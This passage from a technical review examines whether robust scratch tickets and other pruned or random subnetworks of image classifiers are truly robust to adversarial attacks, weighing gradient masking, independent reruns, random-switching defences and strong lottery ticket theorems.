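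The largest gap is 5.75 points, for the WideResNet-32 RST with 10% of the weights, but this figure may be a misprint. The same RST loses only 0.24 points when ε rises to 12/255, while its neighbours in the table lose three or four. Under the Carlini–Wagner attack, another gradient-based method, it scores 51.47%, almost the same as the 5% RST's 51.53%.

Two other results count against gradient masking. If the networks were masking their gradients, one would expect attacks that don't use those gradients to do better than direct gradient attacks. Fu and colleagues tried Bandits, an attack that uses no gradients, and the ResNet-18 RSTs with 5% to 30% of the weights kept accuracies of 61% to 65%, much higher than under the gradient attacks. Adversarial examples made for other networks were also less effective than direct attacks. The RST with 20% of the weights had 66.78% accuracy on examples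 made for the adversarially trained dense network, compared with 48.11% under direct PGD-20.

The results at ε = 12/255 are harder to accept. Between no attack and ε = 8/255, the dense ResNet-18 loses 35.3 points of accuracy, or about 4.4 points for each 1/255. Over the next 4/255 it loses only 5.3 points, or about 1.3 for each 1/255. The RSTs show a similar pattern. A curve that flattens this early is one sign of masking, but the dense networks show it too, so the cause is more likely to be the testing than the RSTs themselves.

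The two columns may show different networks, which could explain part of the flattening. Fu and colleagues don't say whether they trained and searched again at ε = 12/255 for these tests. They seem to have done so in a separate experiment at 12/255 and 16/255, where they describe identifying RSTs under the larger perturbations. If they did the same here, the second column would show networks prepared for the larger limit, and the difference between the columns would not measure how quickly any single network fails. Separate clean accuracies for each column would help settle this, but they don't report them.

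Their tests with a limit on the total length of the change (its ℓ2 norm) raise a similar doubt. The search for RSTs used only attacks with the usual per-pixel limit, yet the RSTs were more accurate than the dense networks under attacks with larger ℓ2 limits. At a limit of 2.00, for example, the WideResNet-32 RST with 5% of the weights had 45.96% accuracy, compared with 34.66% for the dense network. Fu and colleagues conclude that RSTs overfit less to one type of attack.

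The ℓ2 attack was probably too weak to support that conclusion. Changing every one of an image's 3,072 values by 8/255 produces a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of about 1.74, so an ℓ2 limit of 2.00 allows every perturbation that the usual 8/255 limit allows, and many more. Yet the ResNet-18 RST with 20% of the weights had 42.51% accuracy under this attack, almost the same as its 42.55% under AutoAttack at 8/255. A good attack with the larger limit should have lowered accuracy much further.

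### Subnetworks of clean-trained networks

There is less evidence for the robust subnetworks inside clean-trained networks. Sehwag and colleagues report AutoAttack results only for adversarially trained versions of VGG-16. The dense network's robust accuracy fell from 51.9% under PGD to 48.3% under AutoAttack. The robust accuracy of a version retrained after pruning 95% of the weights fell by almost the same amount, to 44.8%. Pruning with their search evidently did not introduce much gradient masking in a network that was already robust.

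The subnetwork with 43.5% accuracy under 50-step PGD with ten restarts is a different case, because all of its robustness had to come from the search. If it lost the same 3.6 points as the dense network, its accuracy under AutoAttack would be about 40%, which would still be striking. But that figure is a guess, because the 3.6-point drop comes from a network with a very different history.

Sehwag and colleagues also ran the attack for up to 1,000 steps, and accuracy soon stopped falling. Using up to 100 restarts lowered the accuracy of the 95%-pruned VGG-16 by only 0.6 points. These tests show that PGD had lowered accuracy about as far as it could, but they can't rule out gradient masking, since more steps along a useless gradient don't help. The front-end network of Boytsov and colleagues withstood a very similar attack on 88% of images.

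Gradient masking can't explain the certified accuracy of another subnetwork from the same clean-trained VGG-16, but the certification covers only perturbations up to 2/255. Fu and colleagues tested their natural RTTs, which are subnetworks of clean-trained networks, with PGD-20 but left them out of their AutoAttack table. Running AutoAttack on either group's subnetworks would take little work compared with finding them, and it would give much stronger evidence on whether clean-trained networks contain subnetworks that are robust at the usual perturbation limit.

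### Reruns at 1% of the weights

Liu and colleagues ran Fu and colleagues' published code as a baseline for their own method and tested the resulting networks with AutoAttack. They kept 1% of the weights and compared the RSTs with two adversarially trained networks, one at full size and one with fewer channels and about as many weights as the RST. ImageNet100 is a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

| Starting network and dataset | Full-size dense network | Small dense network | RST with 1% of the weights |
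|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 (ε = 8/255) | 41.50% | 28.13% | 31.98% |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-10 (ε = 8/255) | 43.26% | 38.81% | 34.95% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 (ε = 8/255) | 43.24% | 26.03% | 35.40% |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-100 (ε = 4/255) | 36.63% | 27.68% | 21.96% |
| ResNet-34, ImageNet100 (ε = 2/255) | 53.92% | 25.40% | 17.54% |

The RSTs are 8 to 10 points behind the full-size networks on CIFAR-10, 15 points behind on CIFAR-100 and 36 points behind on ImageNet100. These gaps don't contradict Fu and colleagues, who described RSTs as comparable to the dense network when they keep 5% to 40% of the weights. The RSTs here keep only 1%, and keeping the same share of weights in every layer works poorly at such high sparsity.

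Fu and colleagues also claim that RSTs match or surpass adversarially trained networks of comparable size, but the results are mixed. The RSTs from ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 were more robust than the small dense networks, while the three RSTs from ResNet-34 were less robust. However, the small networks may be a poor basis for comparison, because their accuracy varied greatly with how Liu and colleagues distributed the channels.

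Details of the search also matter at this sparsity. Adding batch normalization after the final layer raised the ResNet-34 RST from 34.95% to 37.23% on CIFAR-10, but lowered it from 17.54% to 15.36% on ImageNet100. Liu and colleagues' version of the search, with the same kind of random weights and equal shares, reached 36.88% on CIFAR-10 without this step. For weights of ±1 and equal shares, they report 34.57% in one experiment and 30.62% in another that began with a narrower range of random scores. So differences of a few points between research groups are not surprising.

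The best independent support for RSTs comes from Liu and colleagues' ±1 subnetworks, which keep the same fraction of weights in every layer. In a ResNet-34 tested with AutoAttack, subnetworks that kept 5% to 20% of the weights came within about two points of the adversarially trained dense network. These results, from a slightly different method, confirm Fu and colleagues' claim for part of the range they gave.

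### A rerun that failed on CIFAR-10

RST's results are much less favourable in the *Adversarial Pruning* benchmark. The benchmark's table of RST results, all under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255, includes two remaining ratios from the range that Fu and colleagues considered good. The last column shows the range of results for the adversarially trained dense networks that the benchmark used as starting points for other pruning methods.

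| Dataset and network | RST with 10% of the weights, clean / robust | RST with 5%, clean / robust | RST with 1%, clean / robust | Dense networks, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 60.92% / 14.31% | 56.93% / 16.76% | 48.90% / 15.16% | 43.5–49.5% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 75.81% / 26.99% | 71.45% / 23.94% | 64.16% / 14.80% | 40.3–45.1% |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 79.89% / 34.15% | 74.90% / 31.94% | 61.55% / 25.35% | 41.2–44.7% |
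| SVHN, VGG-16 | 88.74% / 43.99% | 87.64% / 41.91% | 88.42% / 41.25% | 43.9–45.7% |

For the ResNet-18 RST with 10% of the weights, Fu and colleagues report 45.30% and the benchmark reports 14.31%. Fu and colleagues' supplement includes the AutoAttack tests described above, but *Adversarial Pruning* wrongly lists RSTs among the methods never tested with AutoAttack. That error makes it easier to conclude from the gap that the robustness Fu and colleagues reported held only against PGD.

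A stronger attack also can't explain the lower clean accuracy in the benchmark. The RST tested there reached 60.92%, whereas Fu and colleagues' ResNet-18 RSTs with 7% to 30% of the weights averaged 78.06%. Attacks don't affect accuracy on unmodified images, so the search must have produced a worse subnetwork. The benchmark team acknowledges the problem and invites Fu and colleagues to submit their networks.

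Other figures suggest that something went wrong with ResNet-18 in this rerun. On CIFAR-10, the network was no more robust with 10% of its weights than with 1%, although its clean accuracy was 12 points higher. With 1% of the weights, Liu and colleagues obtained 31.98% robust accuracy from the same published method on the same type of network, more than twice the benchmark's 15.16%.

VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 is a more serious problem for the claim. With 10% of the weights, the RST reached 75.81% clean accuracy, within the dense networks' range of 74.65% to 80.18%, so the search had clearly found a working classifier. But its robust accuracy was at least 13 points lower than theirs. Fu and colleagues didn't test VGG-16, and their result may not extend to it. However, the architecture alone can't explain the gap, because on SVHN the VGG-16 RST was as robust as the weakest dense network and less than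 two points behind the strongest.

Piras and colleagues also used the method, which they called RLTH, in their work on S2AP and evaluated it with AutoAttack. They searched for only 20 epochs, compared with 160 in the original work and 400 in Liu and colleagues' CIFAR experiments. Twenty epochs are probably too few for a search that starts from random weights, so a poor result would be weak evidence about what the random network contains. They left out ImageNet because they found that accuracy without retraining was too low after a moderate number of epochs.

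### Switching between subnetworks at random

Fu and colleagues' defence, random RST switch (R2S), picks one of six RSTs at random for each prediction, so the attacker doesn't know which one will classify the image. All six come from the same random network, so they share its weights and only the masks take extra memory.

An adversarial example made for one RST often fails against another, and the defence depends on this. In the basic test, the attacker picks one of the six RSTs at random and runs PGD-20 against it, while the defender independently picks one at random. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, accuracy was 63.93%, compared with 50.19% for the adversarially trained dense network.

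Nearly all of the gain comes from the attacker choosing the wrong RST. The two choices match in one case out of six. If each RST is right on about 47% of images when the attacker targets it directly, it must be right on about 67% when the attacker targets one of the others, because

$$\tfrac{1}{6} \times 47\% + \tfrac{5}{6} \times 67\% \approx 64\%.$$

An attacker who knows all six masks can do better by looking for a perturbation that fools several RSTs at once. Fu and colleagues tested two such attacks. One, expectation over transformation (EOT), averages the gradients of all six RSTs at every step. The other attacks an ensemble that averages their predictions.

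| Attack on CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | R2S with ResNet-18 | R2S with WideResNet-32 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD-20 on one randomly chosen RST | 63.93% | 67.55% |
| PGD-20 with gradients averaged over all six | 57.59% | 64.98% |
| PGD-20 on the averaged predictions | 59.05% | 62.10% |
| AutoAttack | 51.92% | 56.06% |

AutoAttack was the most effective of the four attacks, even though Fu and colleagues seem to have used its default settings, which don't average gradients over the six RSTs. The dense ResNet-18 had 46.39% accuracy under AutoAttack, so the advantage of R2S shrinks from 13.7 points to 5.5 with ResNet-18, and from 15.3 to 6.4 with WideResNet-32. Fu and colleagues don't report a test that combines AutoAttack's better optimization with averaged gradients, which would be an obvious next step.

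A short calculation shows how far accuracy could fall under a perfect attack. Let $c_i(x+\delta)$ be 1 if RST number $i$ labels the perturbed image correctly and 0 if it doesn't. A single perturbation has to work against all six RSTs, so it can't do more damage than six perturbations that are each made for one RST:

$$\min_{\delta}\; \frac{1}{6}\sum_{i=1}^{6} c_i(x+\delta) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{6}\sum_{i=1}^{6} \min_{\delta_i}\, c_i(x+\delta_i).$$

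R2S is therefore at least as robust as its average member. Four of the six ResNet-18 RSTs appear in the AutoAttack table, with an average of 44.7%. If this average is close to their true robustness, R2S's robustness is between about 45% and 52%. The dense network's 46.39% is within this range, so the published tests don't establish that random switching is better than ordinary adversarial training.

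Later experiments by Boytsov and colleagues suggest that the true value may be near the lower end. They didn't test RSTs, but they built a similar defence that randomly picks one of three adversarially trained networks of different designs. Individually, the three networks averaged 52% accuracy under PGD. With random switching, accuracy was 64% under PGD without gradient averaging, an apparent gain of 12 points. That gain disappeared when they used Square Attack together with AutoAttack's version for randomized networks, which averages gradients, and accuracy fell to 47%.

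R2S's robustness depends on how much its members differ. Boytsov and colleagues also switched between three clean-trained ResNet-18s, and plain PGD lowered their accuracy to 2% because the same perturbations worked against all three. Perturbations transfer less well between the RSTs in R2S, even though the RSTs share their random weights. Random switching can also defeat AutoAttack when the members mask their gradients. With three of the front-end ResNet-18s, accuracy was 70% under the same combination of attacks but only 3% when the attacker ignored the front ends. Square Attack easily broke a single front-end network, but accuracy stayed at 74% when the networks were switched at random.

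AutoAttack displays a warning when it detects a randomized defence and suggests its special version, but Boytsov and colleagues note that users can easily miss the warning. The special version also leaves out Square Attack, so they had to add it. RobustBench, the main public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, doesn't accept randomized defences.

The accuracy of R2S also applies only if an attacker gets one try. If a perturbed image fools just one of the six RSTs, it succeeds one time in six, but an attacker who submits it ten times has an 84% chance of succeeding at least once. For a system that accepts repeated submissions, the share of images that all six RSTs classify correctly would be a more useful measure.

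### Where these figures stand in 2026

None of these subnetworks is close to the best known robustness on CIFAR-10. The strongest RobustBench networks that Boytsov and colleagues listed in 2024 had 66.6% accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255, or 71.1% with additional training data, and the best network in the 2026 *Auto-ART* comparison did about as well. The best single RST in Fu and colleagues' AutoAttack table has 48.91%, and Liu and colleagues' best subnetwork of a random network has 45.06%.

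The dense networks in the subnetwork papers are also far below the best results, at 41% to 50%. They are modest in size, and most were trained only on the standard CIFAR-10 images. They are a reasonable control for testing whether choosing a mask can replace training the weights. But when a paper reports that an RST matches adversarial training, the comparison is with adversarial training at this scale. A fair comparison with the leading networks would run the mask search in a much larger random network, with the same additional data those networks used and a similar amount of computation.

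## Does pruning alone uncover robustness, without adversarial examples?

Nearly all the robust subnetworks described so far came from searches that rewarded robustness, so the search may have created the robustness. Pruning without adversarial examples is a better test of where the robustness comes from. If it made a fragile network robust, the robustness was probably already there, because the pruning rule had no information about attacks.

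The toy classifier from the opening section shows that pruning alone could uncover robustness in principle. It averages 10,000 weak numbers, which gives each a weight of 0.0001, and adds the strong number $x_1$ with a weight of 0.01. Before pruning, it is right on about 2% of attacked inputs. Magnitude pruning deletes the smallest weights, so at 90% sparsity it leaves $x_1$ and about 1,000 weak numbers. The pruned classifier is right on about 95% of clean inputs and 93% of attacked ones.

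### What deleting weights does to an attack

This worked because the robust input happened to have the largest weight. In general, if a linear classifier has weights $w$ and an attacker may change each input number by ε, the worst attack lowers the margin by

$$\varepsilon\|w\|_1 = \varepsilon\sum_i |w_i|.$$

Deleting a weight always makes this sum smaller, but it also removes what the weight contributed to the correct answer. The margin under attack rises only if

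$$y\,w_i x_i < \varepsilon |w_i|, \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad y\,\mathrm{sgn}(w_i)\,x_i < \varepsilon.$$

The size of the weight cancels out, so magnitude pruning selects by a quantity that doesn't directly matter. It helps only if training tends to give robust inputs larger weights.

Pruning alone does seem to uncover robustness in some simple cases. *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) trained linear classifiers on handwritten digits, then repeatedly deleted the smallest weights and retrained on clean images. Up to a point, the sparser classifiers were more accurate under the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) at ε = 0.1. This one-step attack is essentially the best possible against a linear classifier that separates two classes, so the gain was probably real. The classifiers didn't become more robust to attacks that limit the total length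 of the change.

For deep networks, the theory relies on the Lipschitz constant $L$, which limits how fast the outputs can change as the input changes. If the correct label's score exceeds every other label's by at least $g$, no perturbation smaller than $g/L$ can change the prediction. Guo and colleagues proved that deleting more weights at random lowers an upper bound on the expected value of $L$. But deletion can also lower $g$, so a lower $L$ doesn't guarantee more robustness.

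A similar gap between theory and experiment appears in reinforcement learning, where a network learns to choose actions. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025) proves that pruning alone can only improve certified robustness. In its experiments with simulated walking robots, robustness rose until about 40% of the weights were removed in one task, and collapsed when more than 50% were removed in another. The paper notes that a lower Lipschitz constant doesn't remove weaknesses to particular inputs.

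Certified accuracy can also rise simply because a smaller network is easier to analyse. Li, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Can Pruning Improve Certified Robustness of Neural Networks?*, gave a verification program up to 300 seconds per image to prove that no change of up to 2/255 could alter the label. The program succeeded on 1.5% of images for an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, and on 23.5% after they removed 97% of the network's weights by magnitude and retrained it.

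But accuracy under attack fell from 68.6% to 55.4%. The true robust accuracy lies between the proved figure and the attacked one, so pruning may have lowered it. Pruning leaves fewer units that a perturbation could switch on or off, so the program has fewer cases to check. The paper's abstract also mentions a gain under "standard training", but the experiments used only adversarial or certified training, so they are not evidence about clean-trained networks. *Achieving Adversarial Robustness via Sparsity* (Wang, Liao and colleagues, 2020) extended Guo and colleagues' theory, but its experiments are not evidence about clean-trained networks either, because they used networks trained adversarially both before and after pruning.

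### Reported gains in clean-trained networks

Jordao and Pedrini (2021) make the most direct claim in *On the Effect of Pruning on Adversarial Robustness*, where they present pruning as a defence that needs only clean images. They ranked the filters or layers of clean-trained networks by importance, removed the least important ones and retrained the rest on clean CIFAR-10 images for 200 epochs. In ResNet-56, they removed 10% of the filters. The table shows the change in accuracy under FGSM at ε = 8/255, in percentage points.

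| Network | Filters removed | Layers removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-56 | +3.68 | +3.20 | +0.36 |
| MobileNetV2 | +0.64 | +1.44 | +1.05 |
| VGG-16 | −2.21 | – | – |

These results come from ranking the filters and layers with partial least squares, a statistical method. Removing filters from ResNet-56 using four other criteria, including the sum of a filter's absolute weights, gained between 3.00 and 4.29 points, so the choice of criterion evidently made little difference.

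The 3.68-point gain took ResNet-56's accuracy under FGSM from 21.60% to 25.28%. An ordinary network keeps 21.60% accuracy at 8/255 mainly because FGSM is a weak attack. Sehwag and colleagues' clean-trained VGG-16 had no robust accuracy under PGD with 50 steps, and there is little reason to expect more from a ResNet-56. The network would probably misclassify the extra 3.68% of images under a stronger attack.

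Another experiment by Jordao and Pedrini suggests that the gain doesn't come from anything the original network had learned. They kept the shape of the pruned ResNet-56 but trained it from new random weights. The gain under FGSM was 3.64 points with one training schedule and 1.64 with another. At least with the first schedule, the smaller architecture or the new round of training explains almost all of the improvement.

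The original ResNet-56 and the pruned one each had 33% to 34% accuracy on adversarial images made for the other. Attacks on either network thus transfer imperfectly to the other, which isn't a sign that the pruned network is more robust.

In one experiment without retraining, Jordao and Pedrini removed each filter in turn, measured the accuracy, and put the filter back. For about 8% of the filters, removal raised accuracy under FGSM attack without lowering clean accuracy. The share was about 80% if they allowed clean accuracy to fall by up to one point. For whole layers, the corresponding shares were zero and below 20%.

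This comes closer to uncovering something in the original weights, and 80% is too many filters for chance alone to explain. But any improvement counted, however small, and finding the filters whose removal helped required adversarial images. Jordao and Pedrini also don't show that the small gains add up when many filters are removed together.

Guo and colleagues report that as deep networks were pruned by magnitude and retrained on clean images, they became more robust up to a certain sparsity and less robust beyond it. They tested the networks with two one-step attacks and with DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which both look for the smallest change to an image that alters the predicted label. For DeepFool, they measured robustness as the average size of that change.

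They also tested two very sparse digit classifiers from an earlier pruning paper. LeNet-5, with 99.07% of its weights removed, did worse than its dense version on both measures. Its accuracy under FGSM was 67.9% instead of 78.9%, and the average perturbation DeepFool needed to fool it was 1.74 instead of 2.72. LeNet-300-100, with 98.21% removed, gave conflicting results. Its accuracy under FGSM rose from 26.6% to 38.2%, but the average DeepFool perturbation fell from 1.39 to 1.11.

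*Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness* considers the evidence on pruning mixed. It points out that both papers with positive results retrained the pruned networks and that neither used PGD. It also describes an unpublished 2018 study by Luyu Wang and colleagues that used PGD on clean-trained networks. In that study, the pruned network was about as accurate as the original on clean images but less accurate under FGSM, and neither withstood PGD.

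Evidence from lottery tickets also suggests that pruning alone does not uncover robustness. The lottery ticket survey by Liu and colleagues describes ordinary winning tickets as vulnerable to attack, citing Zheng and colleagues' work on BERT. In that work, a mask search without the adversarial loss produced a subnetwork less robust than the full model.

Sehwag and colleagues warn that some defences based on pruning seem more robust than they are. An example is stochastic activation pruning, which randomly switches off units while the network classifies an image. Its apparent robustness shrinks once the attacker accounts for the defence. Jordao and Pedrini's networks don't use randomness, so they may not have this problem, but nobody has shown that they resist a strong attack. Under PGD or AutoAttack at 8/255, their accuracy would probably be close to zero.

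### Strong lottery tickets found with the ordinary loss

Retraining makes all these results hard to interpret, because it changes the weights that were supposed to contain the robustness. A mask search that uses the ordinary loss and leaves the weights unchanged would avoid this problem. Sehwag and colleagues ran such a search in their clean-trained VGG-16 but didn't report the subnetwork's robust accuracy.

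Ramanujan and colleagues' subnetworks of random networks are strong lottery tickets chosen on clean images. The obvious comparison for a robust scratch ticket (RST) is a subnetwork of the same random network found with the ordinary loss, but here too, no one seems to have published the accuracy of such a subnetwork under PGD or AutoAttack for image classification. Finding one would take about an eighth of the computation of an RST search, because it doesn't require seven-step PGD.

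If subnetworks found with the ordinary loss were robust, random weights or sparsity would explain much of the robustness of RSTs. Robust accuracy near zero seems more likely, because the ordinary loss doesn't favour robust features over non-robust ones. Fu and colleagues attribute the robustness of RSTs to the search process, and repeating the search with the ordinary loss would test this directly.

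### Networks with random spatial filters

Some evidence about random weights and robustness comes from networks that keep only some of their weights random. An ordinary convolution combines neighbouring pixels and different channels in one step. In *Rethinking the Role of Spatial Mixing*, Cazenavette, Julin and Lucey (2025) split this into two steps. Small spatial filters combine neighbouring positions within each channel, then a second set of weights mixes the channels at each position. They left the spatial filters at their random starting values and trained only the channel mixing, using clean images.

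The resulting ResNets were nearly as accurate as fully trained ones on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and the gap closed as the networks became wider. They were also clearly more robust on CIFAR-10 under FGSM and two-step PGD, but the perturbation limit was only 1/255, an eighth of the usual limit. Cazenavette and colleagues stopped at two steps because more steps made the attack too strong for a useful comparison. It may therefore be that both kinds of network would fail a standard test, even though the pruned ones are more robust to weak attacks. The pruned networks also lost their advantage when both kinds were trained with added FGSM examples.

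In another architecture, ConvMixer, Cazenavette and colleagues blurred the random filters before training to remove their fine detail. At the largest perturbation they tried, this raised accuracy by more than 25% in relative terms (a 25% relative gain would take 20% accuracy to 25%, for example), with no loss on clean images. Trained filters are smooth too, so they can't be fragile because they lack smoothness. The researchers suggest that trained filters may learn statistical shortcuts. This fits the idea that ordinary training encourages non-robust features, and freezing the filters may leave the network with one less place to learn them.

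Most of the weights in these networks are still trained. In their ResNets, each input channel has nine spatial filters with nine weights each, so a layer with 64 input and 64 output channels has 5,184 random spatial weights and 36,864 trained mixing weights. Only about 12% of that layer's weights are random, and no weights are deleted. The experiment shows that random spatial filters can support an accurate and slightly less fragile classifier when the rest of the network is trained around them, but not that a random network contains a robust classifier.

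### Noise, blur and other corruptions

Compressed networks have done better against corruptions such as noise, blur, fog and heavy image compression. Unlike adversarial perturbations, these corruptions aren't chosen to make a particular network fail. In the linear classifier, moving each input number up or down by ε at random typically changes the output by about $\varepsilon\|w\|_2$, where $\|w\|_2$ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. An attacker changes it by $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$. If the classifier has 3,072 weights of equal size, one for each value in a CIFAR-10 image, the attacker's change is $\sqrt{3072}$, or about 55, times as large.

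In *A Winning Hand*, Diffenderfer, Bartoldson and colleagues (2021) compared six ways of compressing networks at sparsities from 50% to 95%. They trained on clean CIFAR-10 images and tested on CIFAR-10-C, which applies 15 types of corruption to the test images. Earlier studies had mostly found that pruning makes networks more fragile. In one, a pruned ResNet-50 lost up to 40% in accuracy on corrupted ImageNet images while staying accurate on clean ones.

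Diffenderfer and colleagues saw the same problem with two traditional methods. One removes the smallest weights after training and then fine-tunes the network, and the other removes them gradually during training. Methods related to the lottery ticket hypothesis did better. Returning the network to an earlier point in its training schedule after each round of pruning moderately improved accuracy on both clean and corrupted images.

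Diffenderfer and colleagues used edge-popup and Biprop to find strong lottery tickets in random networks, with the ordinary loss and no weight training. These subnetworks gained the most accuracy on corrupted images, although some were slightly less accurate than the dense network on clean ones. The gains at high sparsity were larger when the random network had more weights.

Diffenderfer and colleagues also added wave patterns of many frequencies to the images, in case CIFAR-10-C favoured certain methods. In an eight-layer convolutional network with 80% of the weights removed, the strong lottery tickets made fewer errors than the dense network at almost every frequency. Their error rate was up to 50 percentage points lower, while traditional pruning sometimes raised the error rate by ten points. The team says it is unclear why only some pruning methods help.

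A mask chosen on clean images can make an untrained network more resistant to corruption than a trained dense one. This doesn't imply resistance to attack, because each wave pattern is fixed in advance, whereas PGD can combine all the frequencies into the most damaging pattern.

Jordao and Pedrini's claim that pruning is competitive with state-of-the-art defences also depends on this distinction, because their comparison uses ImageNet-C, the ImageNet version of the corruption test, and doesn't include adversarial training. Removing filters from a ResNet-50 raised accuracy on that test by 1.14 points, while the best competing method, which augments the training images, raised it by 7.50.

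## Why would a random network contain a robust subnetwork at all?

Fu and colleagues found robust subnetworks in random networks by experiment, but there is also a mathematical reason to expect them. A series of theorems that began in 2020 proves that a large enough random network contains a close copy of every network of a given smaller size. Deleting the right weights leaves a subnetwork with almost the same outputs as the smaller network, called the target. If the target is robust, a close enough copy is too.

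### One weight as a sum of several

Suppose the target multiplies some input $x$ by a weight of 0.37. In the random network, five connections carry the same input to the same unit, with weights 0.62, −0.41, 0.16, 0.88 and −0.73. None of these is close to 0.37, but a mask that keeps only the first three gives

$$0.62x - 0.41x + 0.16x = 0.37x.$$

An exact match like this is rare. What matters is how many random weights it takes to get within some small error η.

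The first proof, in *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Malach, Yehudai and colleagues, 2020), relied on finding individual random weights that were already close to the right value, rather than on sums of this kind. If the weights are spread evenly between −1 and 1, each has a 1% chance of landing within 0.01 of 0.37, so finding one that close takes about 100 weights on average. Finding one within 0.001 takes about 1,000.

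Pensia, Nagle and colleagues (2020) showed in *Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum* that matching a target weight with a sum of random weights requires far fewer of them than matching it with a single one. Five weights have 32 subsets and 15 have 32,768, because each additional weight doubles the number. The range of the sums widens only slowly, so each new weight roughly halves the typical gap between neighbouring sums. Making the error ten times smaller therefore takes three or four more weights, instead of ten times as many.

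This count is not yet a proof, because the sums might cluster and leave a gap around 0.37. Pensia and colleagues relied on a theorem that George Lueker published in 1998. It concerns $n$ numbers drawn independently and evenly from −1 to 1. If

$$n \ge C \log\frac{2}{\min(\eta, q)}$$

for a certain constant $C$, then with probability at least $1-q$, every value between −0.5 and 0.5 is within η of the sum of some subset.

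*A Unified Framework for Quantized and Continuous Strong Lottery Tickets* (Kumar, Bucarelli and Natale, 2026) gives a version of the proof for whole numbers, which makes it easier to see where the logarithm comes from. After a new number $X$ arrives, a value $z$ is reachable if either $z$ or $z - X$ was reachable before. Each new number can therefore make an unreachable value reachable, and this is more likely when more values are already reachable. On average, the count of reachable values grows by at least about an eighth with each new number until half of all values are reachable. After that, the count of unreachable values shrinks by about an eighth each time. Because these changes compound, the number of steps depends on the logarithm of the total growth.

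The constant is small in practice. In *Convolutional and Residual Networks Provably Contain Lottery Tickets*, Burkholz (2022) drew 15 random numbers and a random value, tried every subset, and repeated this 100,000 times. The average error was 0.0006, and it exceeded 0.01 in only 0.3% of cases. When errors up to 0.01 were allowed, the subset needed 2.3 numbers on average.

### From one weight to a whole network

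An ordinary fully connected layer has only one weight between each input and each output, so a mask cannot select several weights that add up to a target weight. Malach and colleagues solved this by using two random layers for each layer of the target network. The input $x$ reaches hidden unit $i$ through a weight $a_i$, and that unit reaches the output through a weight $b_i$, so the path contributes $a_i b_i x$. The mask selects among the paths through many hidden units. These units replace negative numbers with zero, so a path with a positive $a_i$ contributes only when $x$ is positive, and paths with negative $a_i$ are needed to handle negative $x$.

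The outputs of a layer can share these hidden units, because each output has its own weights $b_i$. This keeps the random network fairly narrow. Errors in single weights add up, however, so copying a target with $l$ layers of width $d$ requires each weight to be accurate to roughly $\eta/(d^2 l)$. Because of the logarithm, this extra precision costs little. Pensia and colleagues proved that a random network with $2l$ layers is large enough if its width is at least

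$$C\, d \log\frac{d^2 l}{\min(\eta, q)}.$$

With probability at least $1-q$, a single such network contains a copy of every target of this size, and each copy's output is within η of its target's output on every input of length at most 1. The theorem assumes that no layer of the target makes its input longer, but it extends to other limits on how much a layer can lengthen its input.

For a target with ten layers of width 500, the logarithm is about 19.3 when $\eta$ and $q$ are both 0.01. If both fall to 0.001, it rises to 21.6, so the random network has to be only 12% wider. Malach and colleagues' proof needs a width that grows with $1/\eta^2$, so the same change would make the network 100 times as wide. But their subnetwork has as many weights as the target, up to a constant factor, while the one in the later proof is larger.

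Pensia and colleagues also proved that no construction can do much better than theirs for networks with few layers. To test the construction, they trained a two-layer digit classifier with 397,000 weights and solved a subset-sum problem to copy each weight. The resulting copy used 3.7 million random numbers and had the same accuracy as the original, 97.19%. The calculation took 21.5 hours on 36 processor cores.

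### Extensions to other networks

The first theorems covered only fully connected networks. Burkholz extended them to convolutional networks and to residual networks such as ResNets, which add the output of earlier layers to that of later ones. Burkholz also reduced the random network's required depth from $2l$ to $l+1$. The random network contains several copies of each unit in one layer, and these copies supply the sums for the next layer, so it needs only one extra layer overall.

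*A General Framework For Proving The Equivariant Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2022) covers networks whose outputs change predictably when the input is shifted or rotated, for instance. Otsuka, Chijiwa and colleagues (2025) covered the attention heads of language models in *The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms*. Their result extends to whole transformers, but only if the usual normalization layers are left out. Kumar and colleagues covered weights stored with a limited number of bits.

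The table gives the size that each random network needs, leaving out constant factors.

| Theorem | Target | Depth of the random network | Width of the random network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malach and colleagues | Fully connected, $l$ layers of width $d$ | $2l$ | About $d^5 l^2/\eta^2$ |
| Pensia and colleagues | The same | $2l$ | $d \log(dl/\min(\eta,q))$ |
| Burkholz | Convolutional or residual, $l$ layers | $l+1$ | The target's channels times a logarithmic factor |
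| Otsuka and colleagues | Attention with $H$ heads and input size $d$ | Same as the target | $d \log(H d^{3/2}/\eta)$ |
| Kumar and colleagues | Fully connected, $b$-bit weights | $2l$ | $d\,b$ |

### Why a close copy of a robust network is robust

These theorems concern approximation, but robustness follows from them in a few lines. Pensia and colleagues mention adversarial examples mainly as something researchers will have to test pruning algorithms against.

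Let $f_c(x)$ be the target's output for class $c$ on input $x$, and let $g_c(x)$ be the subnetwork's. Suppose the two differ by at most η for every class and every input an attacker is allowed to produce. The target's margin at a perturbed input $x'$ with correct label $y$ is

$$m(x') = f_y(x') - \max_{c \ne y} f_c(x').$$

In the worst case, the subnetwork's output for the correct class is too low by η and its output for a wrong class $c$ is too high by η. Therefore

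$$g_y(x') - g_c(x') \;\ge\; \left(f_y(x') - \eta\right) - \left(f_c(x') + \eta\right) \;\ge\; m(x') - 2\eta.$$

If the target's margin exceeds 2η at every point the attacker can reach from an image, the subnetwork also classifies all those points correctly. For instance, suppose the target outputs 2.0 for "cat" and 1.5 for "dog" at the attacker's best point. With η = 0.2, the subnetwork's outputs are at worst 1.8 and 1.7, so it still predicts "cat". With η = 0.3, they could be 1.7 and 1.8, so the attack might succeed.

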